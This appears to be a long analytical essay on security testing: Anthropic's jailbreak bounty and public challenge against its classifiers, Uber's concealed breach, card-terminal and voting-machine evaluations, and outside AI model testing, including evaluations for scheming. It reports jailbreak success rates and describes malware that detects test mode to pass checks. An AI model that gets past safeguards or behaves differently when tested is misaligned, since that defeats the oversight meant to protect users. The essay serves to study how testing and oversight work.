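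Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the results of the bounty in *Constitutional Classifiers*. HackerOne, which manages such programmes, helped to run it. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applications, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025.

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
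|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | About two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automated grading during the contest |
| Entrants who obtained answers to every question | 0 | 4 |
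| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The experts and the public attacked different systems, which may explain why the public appeared to do better. The experts in the bounty faced a prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then widened the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The new version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic presented the public challenge as a test of its "new technique", so participants presumably faced this version. They also had fewer questions, on a narrower subject, and a grader that told them sooner whether an attempt had worked.

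The counts are small. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at the challenge's rate of one in 3,700 hours, a contest of 4,720 hours would find none about 28 per cent of the time, even if the system and the participants were no different. This simple model ignores learning, which clearly took place in the challenge. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so in the last two. The number of participants is also uncertain. Anthropic's figure of 339 is the same as the number who passed the first question, so it probably leaves out people who tried and failed it.

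The choice of questions also affected results within the bounty. Under the looser of two standards, which required half the detail an unprotected model would give, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. Sharma and colleagues add that many of the highest scores came more from weaknesses in the grading than from real failures of the safeguard. The same people would have scored differently with other questions or a stricter grader.

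Anthropic also had to decide what counted as a success. One bounty report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the company traced the result to an error in how it had deployed the classifiers and did not count the report. The error let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Excluding the report makes sense if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but a malicious user would still have received the text. Sharma and colleagues disclose the incident, so readers can count it differently. Anthropic also published the successful attempts from the public challenge within days, even though they made its product look weaker.

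A contest's result depends on its best entrants, so it is a poor guide to what a typical tester can do. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 300 has the skill to defeat a safeguard. The chance of having at least one such person is about 46 per cent among 183 participants and 68 per cent among 339, but under 2 per cent in a commissioned team of five. Entrants in a large contest can therefore break a system that several competent firms have passed, even if none of those firms did poor work. Careful selection of testers can offset this if the organiser knows what to select for, but the weak link between credentials and results suggests that this is difficult.

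Spending is not a reliable measure of effort either. The Berkeley dissertation also found that the bounty programmes for two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox, cost almost exactly the same, but Chrome's uncovered more vulnerabilities. Both compared favourably with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a later version of Anthropic's safeguard that is much cheaper to run. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none obtained answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an undefended model would give. HackerOne again supported the work, and the British and American government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested versions of the system. The result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because at the public challenge's success rate, 1,700 hours would produce no universal jailbreak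 about 63 per cent of the time. To show an improvement over the 2025 system, Anthropic would need to have the same people test both versions, or run a much longer contest.

### Estimating what both testers missed

If two testers examine the same target separately, the overlap between their lists of findings gives some idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release a first catch of fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

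Suppose tester A finds 12 flaws, tester B finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. B found 4 of A's 12 flaws, or one third. If B was just as likely to find the flaws that A missed, then B's 10 findings should be about one third of the total, which is therefore about 30:

estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30.

The two testers found 18 different flaws between them (12 + 10 − 4). The estimated total is 30 (12 × 10 ÷ 4), so about 12 remain. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the small number of flaws that both testers found. With three shared flaws, the estimated total would be 40, and with five it would be 24.

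The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw that A found than one that A missed. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone to find, so both testers find them. This inflates the overlap and makes the formula underestimate how many flaws remain.

Suppose a system has 10 easy flaws, which each of two testers finds with probability 0.9, and 40 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. Each tester can expect to find 9 easy flaws and 4 hard ones, or 13 in all. The two can expect to have about 8.5 flaws in common, 8.1 easy and 0.4 hard. The formula then estimates the total as 13 × 13 / 8.5, or about 20. Since their combined list has 17 or 18 flaws, the client would conclude that the testers had found nearly all of them, when the system actually has 50.

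The general result is short. Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B find a given flaw, and let N be the true number of flaws. For a large N, the estimate comes out near

N × (average of p) × (average of q) / (average of p × q).

When the same flaws are easy for both testers to find, the average of the product of their detection probabilities exceeds the product of the averages, so the estimate falls below N, the true number of flaws.

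Among the ten professionals who tested the university network, the second participant found eight valid flaws and the third found seven. Going by the titles of their findings, they had two in common, so the formula estimates 28 flaws in total, although the group found 49. The third and fifth participants, with seven each, appear to have shared three, which gives an estimate of only 16. The shared findings included the flaws that almost everybody found, which lowers the estimates. The first and fourth participants found 13 flaws each and seem to have shared none, so the formula gives no estimate for them.

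Testers who search in different places produce the opposite error, because their findings overlap little even when each has covered their own area well. The nine web applications show how large this error can be.

| Applications | Manual review | Automated tool | Found by both | Total found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine together | 71 | 39 | 19 | 91 | 146 |
| The one with the most flaws | 30 | 21 | 18 | 33 | 35 |
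| The other eight | 41 | 18 | 1 | 58 | 738 |

The estimate of 146 for all nine applications looks plausible but depends heavily on one application, which accounted for 18 of the 19 shared flaws. For the other eight, the formula gives an absurd 738, based on one shared flaw. The manual review and the tool were looking for different things in those eight, so the small overlap between their findings is weak evidence of how many flaws remained.

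The method works best when two testers have similar access, search the same area and don't see each other's results. The client pays for two tests and needs someone to decide when two differently worded findings describe the same flaw. The second test is used to estimate how many flaws both testers missed, unlike a back-check on an auditor, which is used to catch false reports. If some flaws are likely to be easy for any tester to find, the client should treat the estimate as a minimum. This is especially important when two firms use the same AI model, because they will probably tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones.

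## Findings kept private: Uber's bounty payment and British card terminals

A second test can help a client estimate what the first one missed, but it does little for customers or the public if the client keeps both reports private. The disclosure factor, r, represents this effect in the model of a clean report.

### Suppression and delay

A finding can fail to reach the people who need it for four reasons. The tester may notice a flaw but never write it down, perhaps after telling the client by phone. The client may have the finding softened or cut from a draft, which some AI testing contracts allow through a redaction right. A contract may leave the report intact but forbid the tester to publish it. Or the tester may delay publication while the client repairs the flaw.

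| What happens | Does the client know? | Does a customer or regulator who reads the report know? | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester never records the finding | Only if told informally | No | No |
| Client has the finding cut or softened | Yes | No, or only a milder version | No |
| Contract forbids publication | Yes | Yes, if the client shares the report | Not from the tester |
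| Publication waits for a fix | Yes | Yes, if the client shares the report | Yes, later |

Omitting or altering a finding makes a report misleading. A ban on publication leaves the report accurate, but the client can still show customers its good reports and withhold the bad ones. For those customers, the effect is much the same as suppressing the findings.

Researchers normally wait for a fix before publishing a flaw, because once it is public, anyone can use it against people who cannot yet protect themselves. *Ethics in Security Testing* (Dunn, 2018), a paper from NCC Group, describes cases in which researchers published all the details immediately and working attacks were available before the fixes.

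Dunn distinguishes two kinds of delay. In "responsible disclosure", the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes once the vendor has had time to repair the flaw. In "coordinated disclosure", the researcher waits until the vendor has repaired it. Some vendors favoured coordinated disclosure because they felt researchers' deadlines were too short and put users at risk. But if a researcher follows it strictly, a vendor can keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. A delay also protects users less when criminals already know about the flaw.

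### Uber's payment to the people who stole its data

The people Uber paid had stolen its data, and nobody had commissioned a test. The case matters here because Uber used the paperwork of security testing to conceal the theft.

In 2014, an outsider found a key to Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a site where developers share software, and took data on about 50,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, began to investigate. Uber then hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer. He testified to the FTC on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, he received an anonymous email from someone who had copied an Uber database. Hackers had got into the company's private GitHub account, found another key and downloaded records on about 57 million users and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence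 numbers.

In *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Judge McKeown recounts how Sullivan and his colleagues then tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme. An FBI agent compared the deal with the programme's usual terms in an affidavit filed with the *Summons in a Criminal Case* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

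| | Usual terms | The 2016 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Nominal limit of $10,000 | $100,000 |
| User data | Researchers must not download it | The hackers had already downloaded it |
| Publication | Allowed once Uber had fixed the flaw and paid | Forbidden without Uber's written permission |
| Extra non-disclosure agreement | None that witnesses could recall | Required |

Uber's ordinary terms allowed delayed disclosure, so a researcher could write about a flaw after it was repaired. The special agreement removed that right and included a false promise by the hackers that they had not taken or stored any data. Both Sullivan and the hackers knew they had. Anyone who later came across the agreement would have thought it concerned an ordinary bounty. A witness told the FBI that Sullivan knew the promise was false and insisted on keeping it, though the witness spoke only after prosecutors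 agreed not to use what he said against him.

The agreement could not guarantee that the data had been deleted. The two hackers had brought in a third person, who had his own copy, and did not tell Uber about him. One of the two later said he did not know whether that copy had been deleted.

Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the deal, but he did not tell the FTC or the Uber lawyers dealing with the agency. Uber had assured the FTC that it encrypted all new database backups, and Sullivan approved further statements saying so after the hackers had downloaded unencrypted data. In April 2017, Uber wrote to the FTC asking it to close its investigation, citing better protection of the same cloud storage. Sullivan had read a draft of the letter and raised no objection. When a new chief executive asked about the incident that autumn, Sullivan said that the hackers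 had taken no data.

Uber's new management discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach in November 2017. The FTC abandoned its provisional settlement with Uber and revised its complaint to include the second theft and the bounty payment. Its new terms addressed how Uber had hidden the breach. According to Bharatkumar, then a law student at Harvard, Uber had to give the FTC all external audit reports and keep records of bounty reports that concerned consumer data.

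In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowingly concealing a felony. In May 2023, the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), and to 200 hours of community service, according to *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (Axios, 2023). Sullivan was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges over the handling of a breach, and the case divided security professionals.

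On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access retroactively, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025. McKeown wrote that the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA", because its legality depended on whether they had permission when they entered the system. She also warned that retroactive permission would endanger genuine bounty programmes. If a company could grant permission afterwards, it could also withdraw it afterwards and turn an honest researcher into a criminal, and extortionists could demand immunity along with their ransom. The court did not decide whether a programme's terms can authorise access in advance, which matters for the legal protection of researchers whom nobody has hired.

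The court refused a rehearing in November 2025. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June records that the justices declined to hear the case, which ended the appeal.

The conviction probably does little to deter companies from suppressing test findings in ordinary cases. Obstruction required a pending federal proceeding, and misprision required a felony. A hired tester has permission to attack, so there is normally no felony to hide. A company that is not under investigation and keeps a bad test report private would seem to commit neither offence, although it might break other laws or its contracts with customers.

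### Card terminals and a secret evaluation

The British card-terminal case did involve commissioned testing. Customers paying by "chip and PIN" put a bank card into a terminal and typed a secret number. In *Thinking inside the box*, the Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought the terminals online for less than $20 each.

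Both models protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well, but the card details and PIN travelled unencrypted between card and terminal. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached the data line with a bent paper clip through a compartment at the back. On the Dione, they drilled a small hole and inserted a needle. A criminal could use the intercepted data to make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that still accepted such cards. The researchers repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight* and captured a journalist's card details and PIN, with the journalist's and the shop owner's consent.

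Visa had approved both terminals. For approval, a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per device, or inserting a bug to steal PINs was detectable, took more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. Drimer and colleagues found that neither model met any of them.

The manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory that evaluated its terminals. Drimer and colleagues argue that a manufacturer will choose the cheapest and most lenient laboratory. Visa or a national agency had to license the laboratories, but apparently none had ever lost its licence. Shops and customers had the most to lose but no part in this arrangement. Shops bought terminals from a list that the banks had approved, and customers who reported unexplained withdrawals were often told that they must have been careless or were lying.

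APACS, the British banks' trade association, also described the Ingenico terminal as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, an international framework for assessing security products. This sounded like a government-backed certificate, which the terminal did not have. GCHQ, which oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain, told the researchers that reports on certified products had to be public. Because the Ingenico had never been certified, this rule did not apply and GCHQ did not oversee the evaluation. APACS had approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory it would not name.

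The researchers asked to see the evaluation reports. APACS refused, saying that evaluations had to take place under non-disclosure agreements and that it knew of no credible process that published its reports, although GCHQ had just described one. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's summary of the affair, reports that Verifone, which had acquired the Dione, also refused, Ingenico did not answer the questions, and Visa did not acknowledge the letter. APACS would not even name the country that had licensed the laboratory, so it was unclear who could discipline the laboratory.

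This does not show that anyone suppressed a finding. APACS said that earlier evaluations "did not identify any specific vulnerabilities in the devices that required additional mitigation". That would be true whether the laboratory missed the weakness or noticed it and judged it unimportant. The requirements covered PIN-tapping, so a narrow scope is a less likely explanation. Drimer and colleagues also suspect that the laboratories faced an impossible task, since perhaps no cheap, compact terminal could protect the connection to the card. Because the report was secret, an outsider could not tell whether the failure was in detection (d) or disclosure (r), or whether the laboratory should lose its licence.

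APACS disputed the risk, saying that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods and that few terminals in Britain had been compromised. The researchers replied that defendants in two criminal cases then under way were accused of stealing eight-figure sums, although those accusations do not show how common the crime was. Murdoch also worked part-time for Cronto, whose phone software the paper cites in connection with one possible remedy. This is a reason to treat the recommendations with some care, but the demonstration in the shop did not depend on them.

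The researchers had given the industry time to respond. In November 2007 they sent a draft to APACS, GCHQ, Visa and both manufacturers, and said they would publish in January or February. APACS asked its first questions on 22 February, four days before the broadcast, and had no plans to withdraw the terminals. In Dunn's terms, this was responsible disclosure. If the researchers had promised to wait for a repair, the industry's inaction could have kept their work private indefinitely, while criminals were already tampering with terminals.

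More than 200 types of card terminal had been on sale in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues say theirs was the first open evaluation of any of them. Shops feared that their banks would punish them for helping, so the researchers had to protect the identities of the shops they worked with. The researchers proposed a mandatory reward for anyone who found a flaw in a certified product, $10,000 at one level of assurance and $100,000 at the next. The bodies that licensed the laboratories would pay the reward, which would give those bodies a financial reason to discipline careless laboratories.

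### Requests to change a penetration-test report

Direct evidence about clients who press testers to change reports comes mainly from the testing firms. HackerNoon's *A Guide to Escalation Handling*, written by a penetration-testing provider, lists ten common complaints from clients in 2022, including "Request to remove findings". The provider says clients often ask it to remove findings that are valid and within scope, and it calls these requests unethical. It will remove a finding if the client supplies evidence that the finding is outside the scope, poses no risk or is already blocked by another defence that the testers can observe.

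Another complaint on the same list is a lack of findings, so some clients want more problems in their report. Testers can want more too. *Why is this Finding on my Pentest Report?* (2025), a blog post from another testing firm, TrustedSec, says that no consultant wants to hand over an empty report. Testers therefore have a reason to include minor findings, and clients can fairly question some of them.

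TrustedSec is much more willing to exclude findings. If a client says at the first meeting that it already knows of certain issues, the firm offers to leave them out, move them to an appendix or label them "Informational". It says it routinely tailors reports this way. This can be reasonable if the client will use the report only to plan repairs, but one of the client's customers who later receives the same report may see no sign of a known, unrepaired flaw.

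The findings that TrustedSec says clients dispute are mostly minor, such as missing security headers or error messages that reveal too much. But these can lead to serious findings. In one test, a TrustedSec consultant obtained an encryption key from such an error message, used it to decrypt the application's responses and found further flaws that exposed sensitive information. A client that had asked the firm to leave out error messages might have missed the first sign of those flaws.

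Professional codes give limited help to a tester under pressure. The codes Dunn reviews require honesty and competence, and one also requires members to resolve conflicts of interest. That same code forbids them to disclose confidential information without authority, unless the law or a professional duty requires it. A tester can therefore refuse to sign a false report but may have no right to warn the client's customers. Dunn does not discuss clients who ask for changes to a report. He notes that fewer than a tenth of British IT professionals belonged to the main professional body, and he found no advertisement for a penetration tester that required membership of any professional body.

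There is no reliable figure for how often findings are suppressed. Neither testing firm counts the requests it receives or says how many it grants, and both have a commercial interest in how they describe their conduct. The British interviews by Knowles and colleagues don't provide a figure either.

Even a reliable average could mislead, because clients have the most reason to remove the worst findings. Suppose testers make 1,000 findings, of which 20 are serious, and clients have 12 removed. If the removals are spread evenly, r is about 0.99 for serious flaws. If all 12 are serious, r falls to 0.4, although clients have still removed only 1.2 per cent of all findings. With the strong test from the earlier table and even odds of a flaw beforehand, the probability of a flaw after a clean report would be about 0.13 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

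A researcher would need the testers' notes and drafts as well as the final reports to measure suppression properly. The copies that CHECK firms send to the NCSC could show that a client altered a report afterwards, but not that the client had persuaded the tester to drop a finding before the report was finished.

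## Voting machines: laboratories paid by makers and red teams paid by states

American voting machines allow a nearly direct comparison between testers paid by makers and testers paid by states. Laboratories that the makers chose and paid had passed the machines, much as with British card terminals. In 2007, California and Ohio hired their own teams to attack the machines, and those teams broke every system they examined. But the state teams also had a different task from the laboratories, so the result alone does not show that payment made the difference.

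### How a machine passed before 2007

The National Association of State Election Directors accredited private laboratories, known as independent testing authorities, to check voting equipment against federal standards. One of them, Wyle, tested the machines people voted on, and another, Ciber, tested the office software that combined the results. By 2006, Ciber and reviewers working with it also read the voting machines' source code.

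Makers selected and paid the laboratories, according to *Project EVEREST* (Brunner, 2007), a report by Ohio's secretary of state. The digital-rights group EFF called the process "largely closed".

In July 2006, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a new federal agency, began to take over accreditation and sent an assessor to both laboratories. *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report* (Freeman, 2006) found that Ciber's reports contained too little detail for a reader to tell whether the testing was complete. Sometimes neither laboratory had run a test because each expected the other to do it. Ciber also had no standard test methods, and its director told Freeman that it used either the maker's tests or new ones designed for the product. A maker that writes the tests controls part of the scope of the testing, even when a public standard sets the requirements.

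Wyle's reports were reasonably complete, although makers paid Wyle too. Ciber's director blamed the parent company for not allowing enough staff time for quality control.

Ciber applied for interim accreditation under the EAC's programme but never received it. *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007) gives the agency's account. In September 2006, the EAC told Ciber to develop standard tests, stop relying on makers' test plans and make sure that someone had run every required test. A second assessment in December found significant improvements, but some gaps remained, and Ciber's written reply marked several answers "TBD". The EAC ended the application in June 2007 for a different reason. Davidson (2007), who chaired the agency, wrote that Ciber had failed to report a change in key staff, the move of its testing practice's director to Wyle.

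The EAC had not told local election officials that it was withholding accreditation from Ciber, according to InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab*. The public learned of it six months after the first assessment, when Drew (2007) reported it in the New York Times article *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*. By then, Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. Officials in California and elsewhere had also relied on a Ciber report that dismissed the concerns of computer experts who had demonstrated security flaws.

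### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to examine voting systems from Diebold (later renamed Premier), Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to UC Santa Barbara, 43 of the state's 58 counties used these systems. Matt Bishop of the university's Davis campus led the red teams, and David Wagner of Berkeley led the reviews of source code and documents.

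The red teams did not assume that locked rooms, seals or other local procedures would stop an attacker. Bishop (2007) writes in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams compromised all three systems under those conditions.

The team that attacked the Sequoia system worked from 12 June to 10 July. In *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues describe an attack that starts with an infected memory stick in an election office. The malicious program spreads from the office computer to the cartridges that load ballots into the voting machines, then replaces the machines' software. An altered machine can change a vote and print the changed vote on the paper record. If the voter notices, the machine lets the voter correct it and stops changing votes for a while.

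Officials checked each machine's accuracy before an election by switching it to a test mode. The team's program detected this mode and counted correctly during the test, so a machine could pass the check and still miscount real votes. The team built and tested seven of the eight attacks it described, so its results are unlikely to be false alarms.

The testers had less time and information than they wanted. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, the security specialist Schneier quotes Bishop's complaint that some documents arrived on 13 July, too late for the red teams to use. The Sequoia code reviewers spent their first week waiting for the code. Schneier warned that a maker could escape embarrassment by withholding its most vulnerable code until the review was nearly over.

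On 3 August, Bowen withdrew approval from the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems and reapproved them with conditions. According to EFF (2007), the conditions on audits and on the number of touch-screen machines differed between makers. A fourth maker, ES&S, lost approval for its InkaVote Plus system because it had not complied with the review. The California Secretary of State lists a conditional approval for that system in January 2008, after a red team and code reviewers had examined it. Bowen had therefore penalized withholding access, one way to deal with the delays Schneier feared.

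### Ohio's parallel tests

Later that year, Brunner commissioned EVEREST, a similar study of the ES&S, Hart and Premier systems in Ohio. It cost $1.9 million in federal funds, according to Government Technology. Different testers worked on the same systems in parallel, so Ohio's study is more useful than California's for separating the possible explanations.

MicroSolved, a commercial security firm, attacked the systems without seeing their source code and found serious vulnerabilities in all three. The testing took less than two weeks, from 5 to 16 November, according to the firm's report on ES&S (MicroSolved, 2007).

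Three other teams, two from universities and one from a security company led by academics, had most of the source code. In *EVEREST Evaluation and Validation of Election-Related Equipment Standards and Testing*, McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2007) report critical security failures in every system. They judged that testers with only limited access to the equipment could have found most of the problems.

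Brunner also hired SysTest, a federally accredited laboratory, to test performance, configuration and election procedures. SysTest found that a Premier touch-screen machine erased votes from its memory card when the card was full, and that poll workers could easily load the printer paper backwards, leaving no paper record of the votes. These were serious reliability problems that could occur without an attacker. Even though a state had hired it, SysTest still found mostly the kinds of fault it had been asked to look for.

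Ohio's review was only partly independent of California's. Blaze, who led one of the Ohio teams, had worked on the California review, as had Vigna, Kemmerer and several of their colleagues. The Pennsylvania State team had instructions to confirm earlier findings about Hart and Premier. Ohio's strongest new evidence concerns ES&S, whose system had never received a detailed security review of this kind.

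The two states examined certified systems from four makers and found serious flaws in all four. If each certified system had an even chance of a serious flaw, and the systems were independent, all four would be flawed one time in 16. The systems weren't entirely independent, since the makers made similar mistakes. The states also examined only systems that had passed. The laboratories may have rejected worse machines or persuaded makers to repair them, so these cases can't show what share of flaws the laboratories caught.

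### Did payment cause the difference?

New York State hired Ciber under a $3 million contract signed in 2005, then stopped the work because the methodology was flawed, IT World Canada reports. In California, Pacific Design Engineering evaluated the Sequoia system for Alameda County in 2006 and concluded that it was "inherently secure", according to Vigna and colleagues.

| Tester | Client | Task | Source code | Result |
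|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited laboratories | Makers | Check against federal standards | Yes | Systems passed |
| Ciber | New York State | Test and certify machines | Not reported | State stopped the work |
| Pacific Design Engineering | Alameda County | Assess security, including local procedures | Not reported | Sequoia system judged secure |
| SysTest | Ohio | Test performance, configuration and procedures | Not reported | Mostly reliability and record-keeping problems |
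| MicroSolved | Ohio | Attack | No | Serious flaws in all three systems |
| Sequoia red team | California | Attack | Not needed for its attacks | Security bypassed |
| Academic teams | Ohio | Attack and review code | Most of it | Critical failures in all three systems |

The table has no case of a maker paying a red team to attack its machine, so we cannot estimate how much payment alone would change the result of an adversarial test.

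Access to source code does not explain the difference, because the laboratories had reviewed it too, and MicroSolved and the Sequoia red team succeeded without needing it. The laboratories may have had better access than the academics in one respect. The Ohio teams initially lacked the tools to turn source code into working software. Premier supplied a testing authority's computer with those tools on it, but only when the Pennsylvania State team was starting to write its report.

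Specialist skill is harder to rule out as an explanation. MicroSolved's results show that a state could find serious flaws without university researchers, but the firm still specialised in security. Freeman thought Wyle was good at a limited range of hardware tests and needed to develop "more aggressive security testing". Nobody gave the laboratories' staff and the state teams the same assignment, so the effect of their skill can't be separated from the effect of their instructions.

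The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. In conformity testing, the tester checks a product against a list of requirements. Adversarial testing, such as red teaming, can also uncover failures that the list's writers never considered. Brunner concluded that federal authorities had not required the security safeguards that Ohio's systems lacked. A laboratory could therefore do its job properly and still pass an insecure machine.

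But the laboratories also seem to have missed problems they were supposed to catch. The Sequoia machine contained an interpreter, a program that runs commands supplied while the machine is operating. Vigna and colleagues thought this violated the 2002 federal standards, which allowed such programs only under certain security conditions. Freeman also found tests that neither laboratory had run. Changing the standard alone would not have fixed either problem.

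Payment could have contributed through the choice of laboratory and the use of tests written by makers. The use of these tests is the most direct evidence of client influence in this case. There is no comparable evidence that a maker had a finding removed, but the laboratories' reports were secret, so it would have been difficult for an outsider to discover this.

New York's experience suggests that changing the client is not enough to make a laboratory competent. But the change may have given someone a reason to check the laboratory's work, since analysts hired by the state had criticised Ciber's plans. Public clients may also have reasons not to want to hear about flaws. Alameda County had already acquired the Sequoia system, so a bad result would have been embarrassing and expensive.

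Bowen and Brunner had interests too. Brunner's new administration had promised a top-to-bottom review, and researchers can build reputations by breaking well-known products. These interests might have affected how the officials and researchers described the flaws, but can't explain why the attacks worked.

### The dispute over procedures

Critics called the California red-team tests unrealistic because election offices had procedures that might have stopped the attacks. Blaze (2007) replied that the source-code reviews addressed many of these criticisms by showing that the machines' built-in protections did not work properly.

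Ohio tried to address the objection by asking county election officials from both parties to review the findings. The three who read the academic report complained that it contained too little evidence about real elections and too few solutions. They called some of its language "over-hyped" and wanted a rating of how likely each attack was. Yet they gave its sections average scores of 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for overall quality.

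They had a reasonable point about likelihood. The researchers left state and local officials to judge how likely an attack was, according to Daily Kos' *From The Ohio Secretary State Jennifer Brunner's Office* (2007). A demonstration that someone can alter a machine's count does not show how often anyone will try, or whether poll workers would notice.

The Ohio researchers looked for procedures that would reduce the risks, but in many cases could not identify a practical one. California's Sequoia team easily bypassed the seals as the maker's representatives had set them up, so a defence that depends on seals needs testing as much as the software does.

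The Alameda evaluation shows how much this assumption can change a verdict. Pacific Design Engineering noticed that the machines used fixed encryption keys and that someone could copy the contents of one results cartridge onto another. It considered such risks relatively low because the county planned countermeasures. A year later, the red team found closely related weaknesses and combined them into attacks on an election. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how far to rely on the county's staff and procedures, rather than about what testers could detect.

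### Under federal accreditation

The EAC's permanent programme replaced the interim one in 2007. NIST now assessed laboratories and recommended them to the EAC, which made the final decision. The EAC also published Ciber's assessment reports and correspondence. Makers still chose and paid the laboratories, as Brunner noted that December.

Ciber gained accreditation in October 2008. The Election Assistance Commission's (EAC) *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008) records that the commissioners also approved on-site observation of its testing. Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008) reports that two months earlier, federal assessors had found unqualified staff performing tests at SysTest, and the EAC had raised concerns that the laboratory let a maker play an inappropriate role in certification. Accreditation had not prevented the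 problem, but on-site observation could catch a laboratory that had become too close to its client.

California continued to commission its own tests of federally certified systems. In one, the security testing company atsec (2016) reviewed an ES&S system and found vulnerabilities and departures from the 2005 federal guidelines. The secretary of state's office was still producing its own assessments in February 2026, when it reported on Los Angeles County's voting system.

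## Outside tests before AI model releases, 2023 to 2026

AI developers in the United States face much weaker pressure to cooperate with outside testers than voting-system makers did in California, which could withdraw its approval of a system if the maker did not cooperate with a test. For AI developers, cooperation was still voluntary in September 2026, when *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race to decide who would check the most capable models.

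### Who tests the models

METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks mainly for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that both had tested its o3 model. The British and American government AI institutes had also tested it for dangers including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

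METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers, according to Curi, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluation of GPT-5 as a "partnership" with OpenAI. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

Commercial firms sell similar tests. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, offers automated attacks, contests that draw on more than 15,000 people, and private tests by the best contestants. Gray Swan also advertises that a developer can cite the findings in its model card, the document that describes a new model. A developer that buys a test to cite it has some reason to want a good result, much like the penetration-testing client who needed a clean report for its customers. But Gray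 Swan also supplies transcripts and raw data on every attempt, and outsiders could check the findings if the developer published that material.

Gray Swan sells safeguards as well as tests. It offers to train a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the model harder to misuse after release. A firm that sells safeguards has a reason to find flaws, which may partly offset the pressure to please the client. The conflict of interest is worse if the firm then tests a model it has trained, because a serious finding would discredit its own product. Besides testing, Apollo advertises a product called Watcher on its website. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of testing organisations, would bar testers who work inside a developer from having other significant business with it. The rule would still let a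 tester sell products to other customers.

Critics have paid more attention to personal ties than to products. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

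In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members share staff, board members and donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. One member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

These ties could bias results in either direction. A tester with friends at a developer may be lenient, while donors who fear a catastrophe may be more interested in alarming results. Neither writer cites a finding that was changed because of such a tie. AI companies told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is plausible, but it also means a developer looking for a skilled tester will often find one who knows its staff.

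### What developers want from outsiders

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessment, which provide different kinds of evidence.

| Use | What the outsider does | What the work may leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests, or reviews its methods and reasoning | Dangers that the developer never thought to test |
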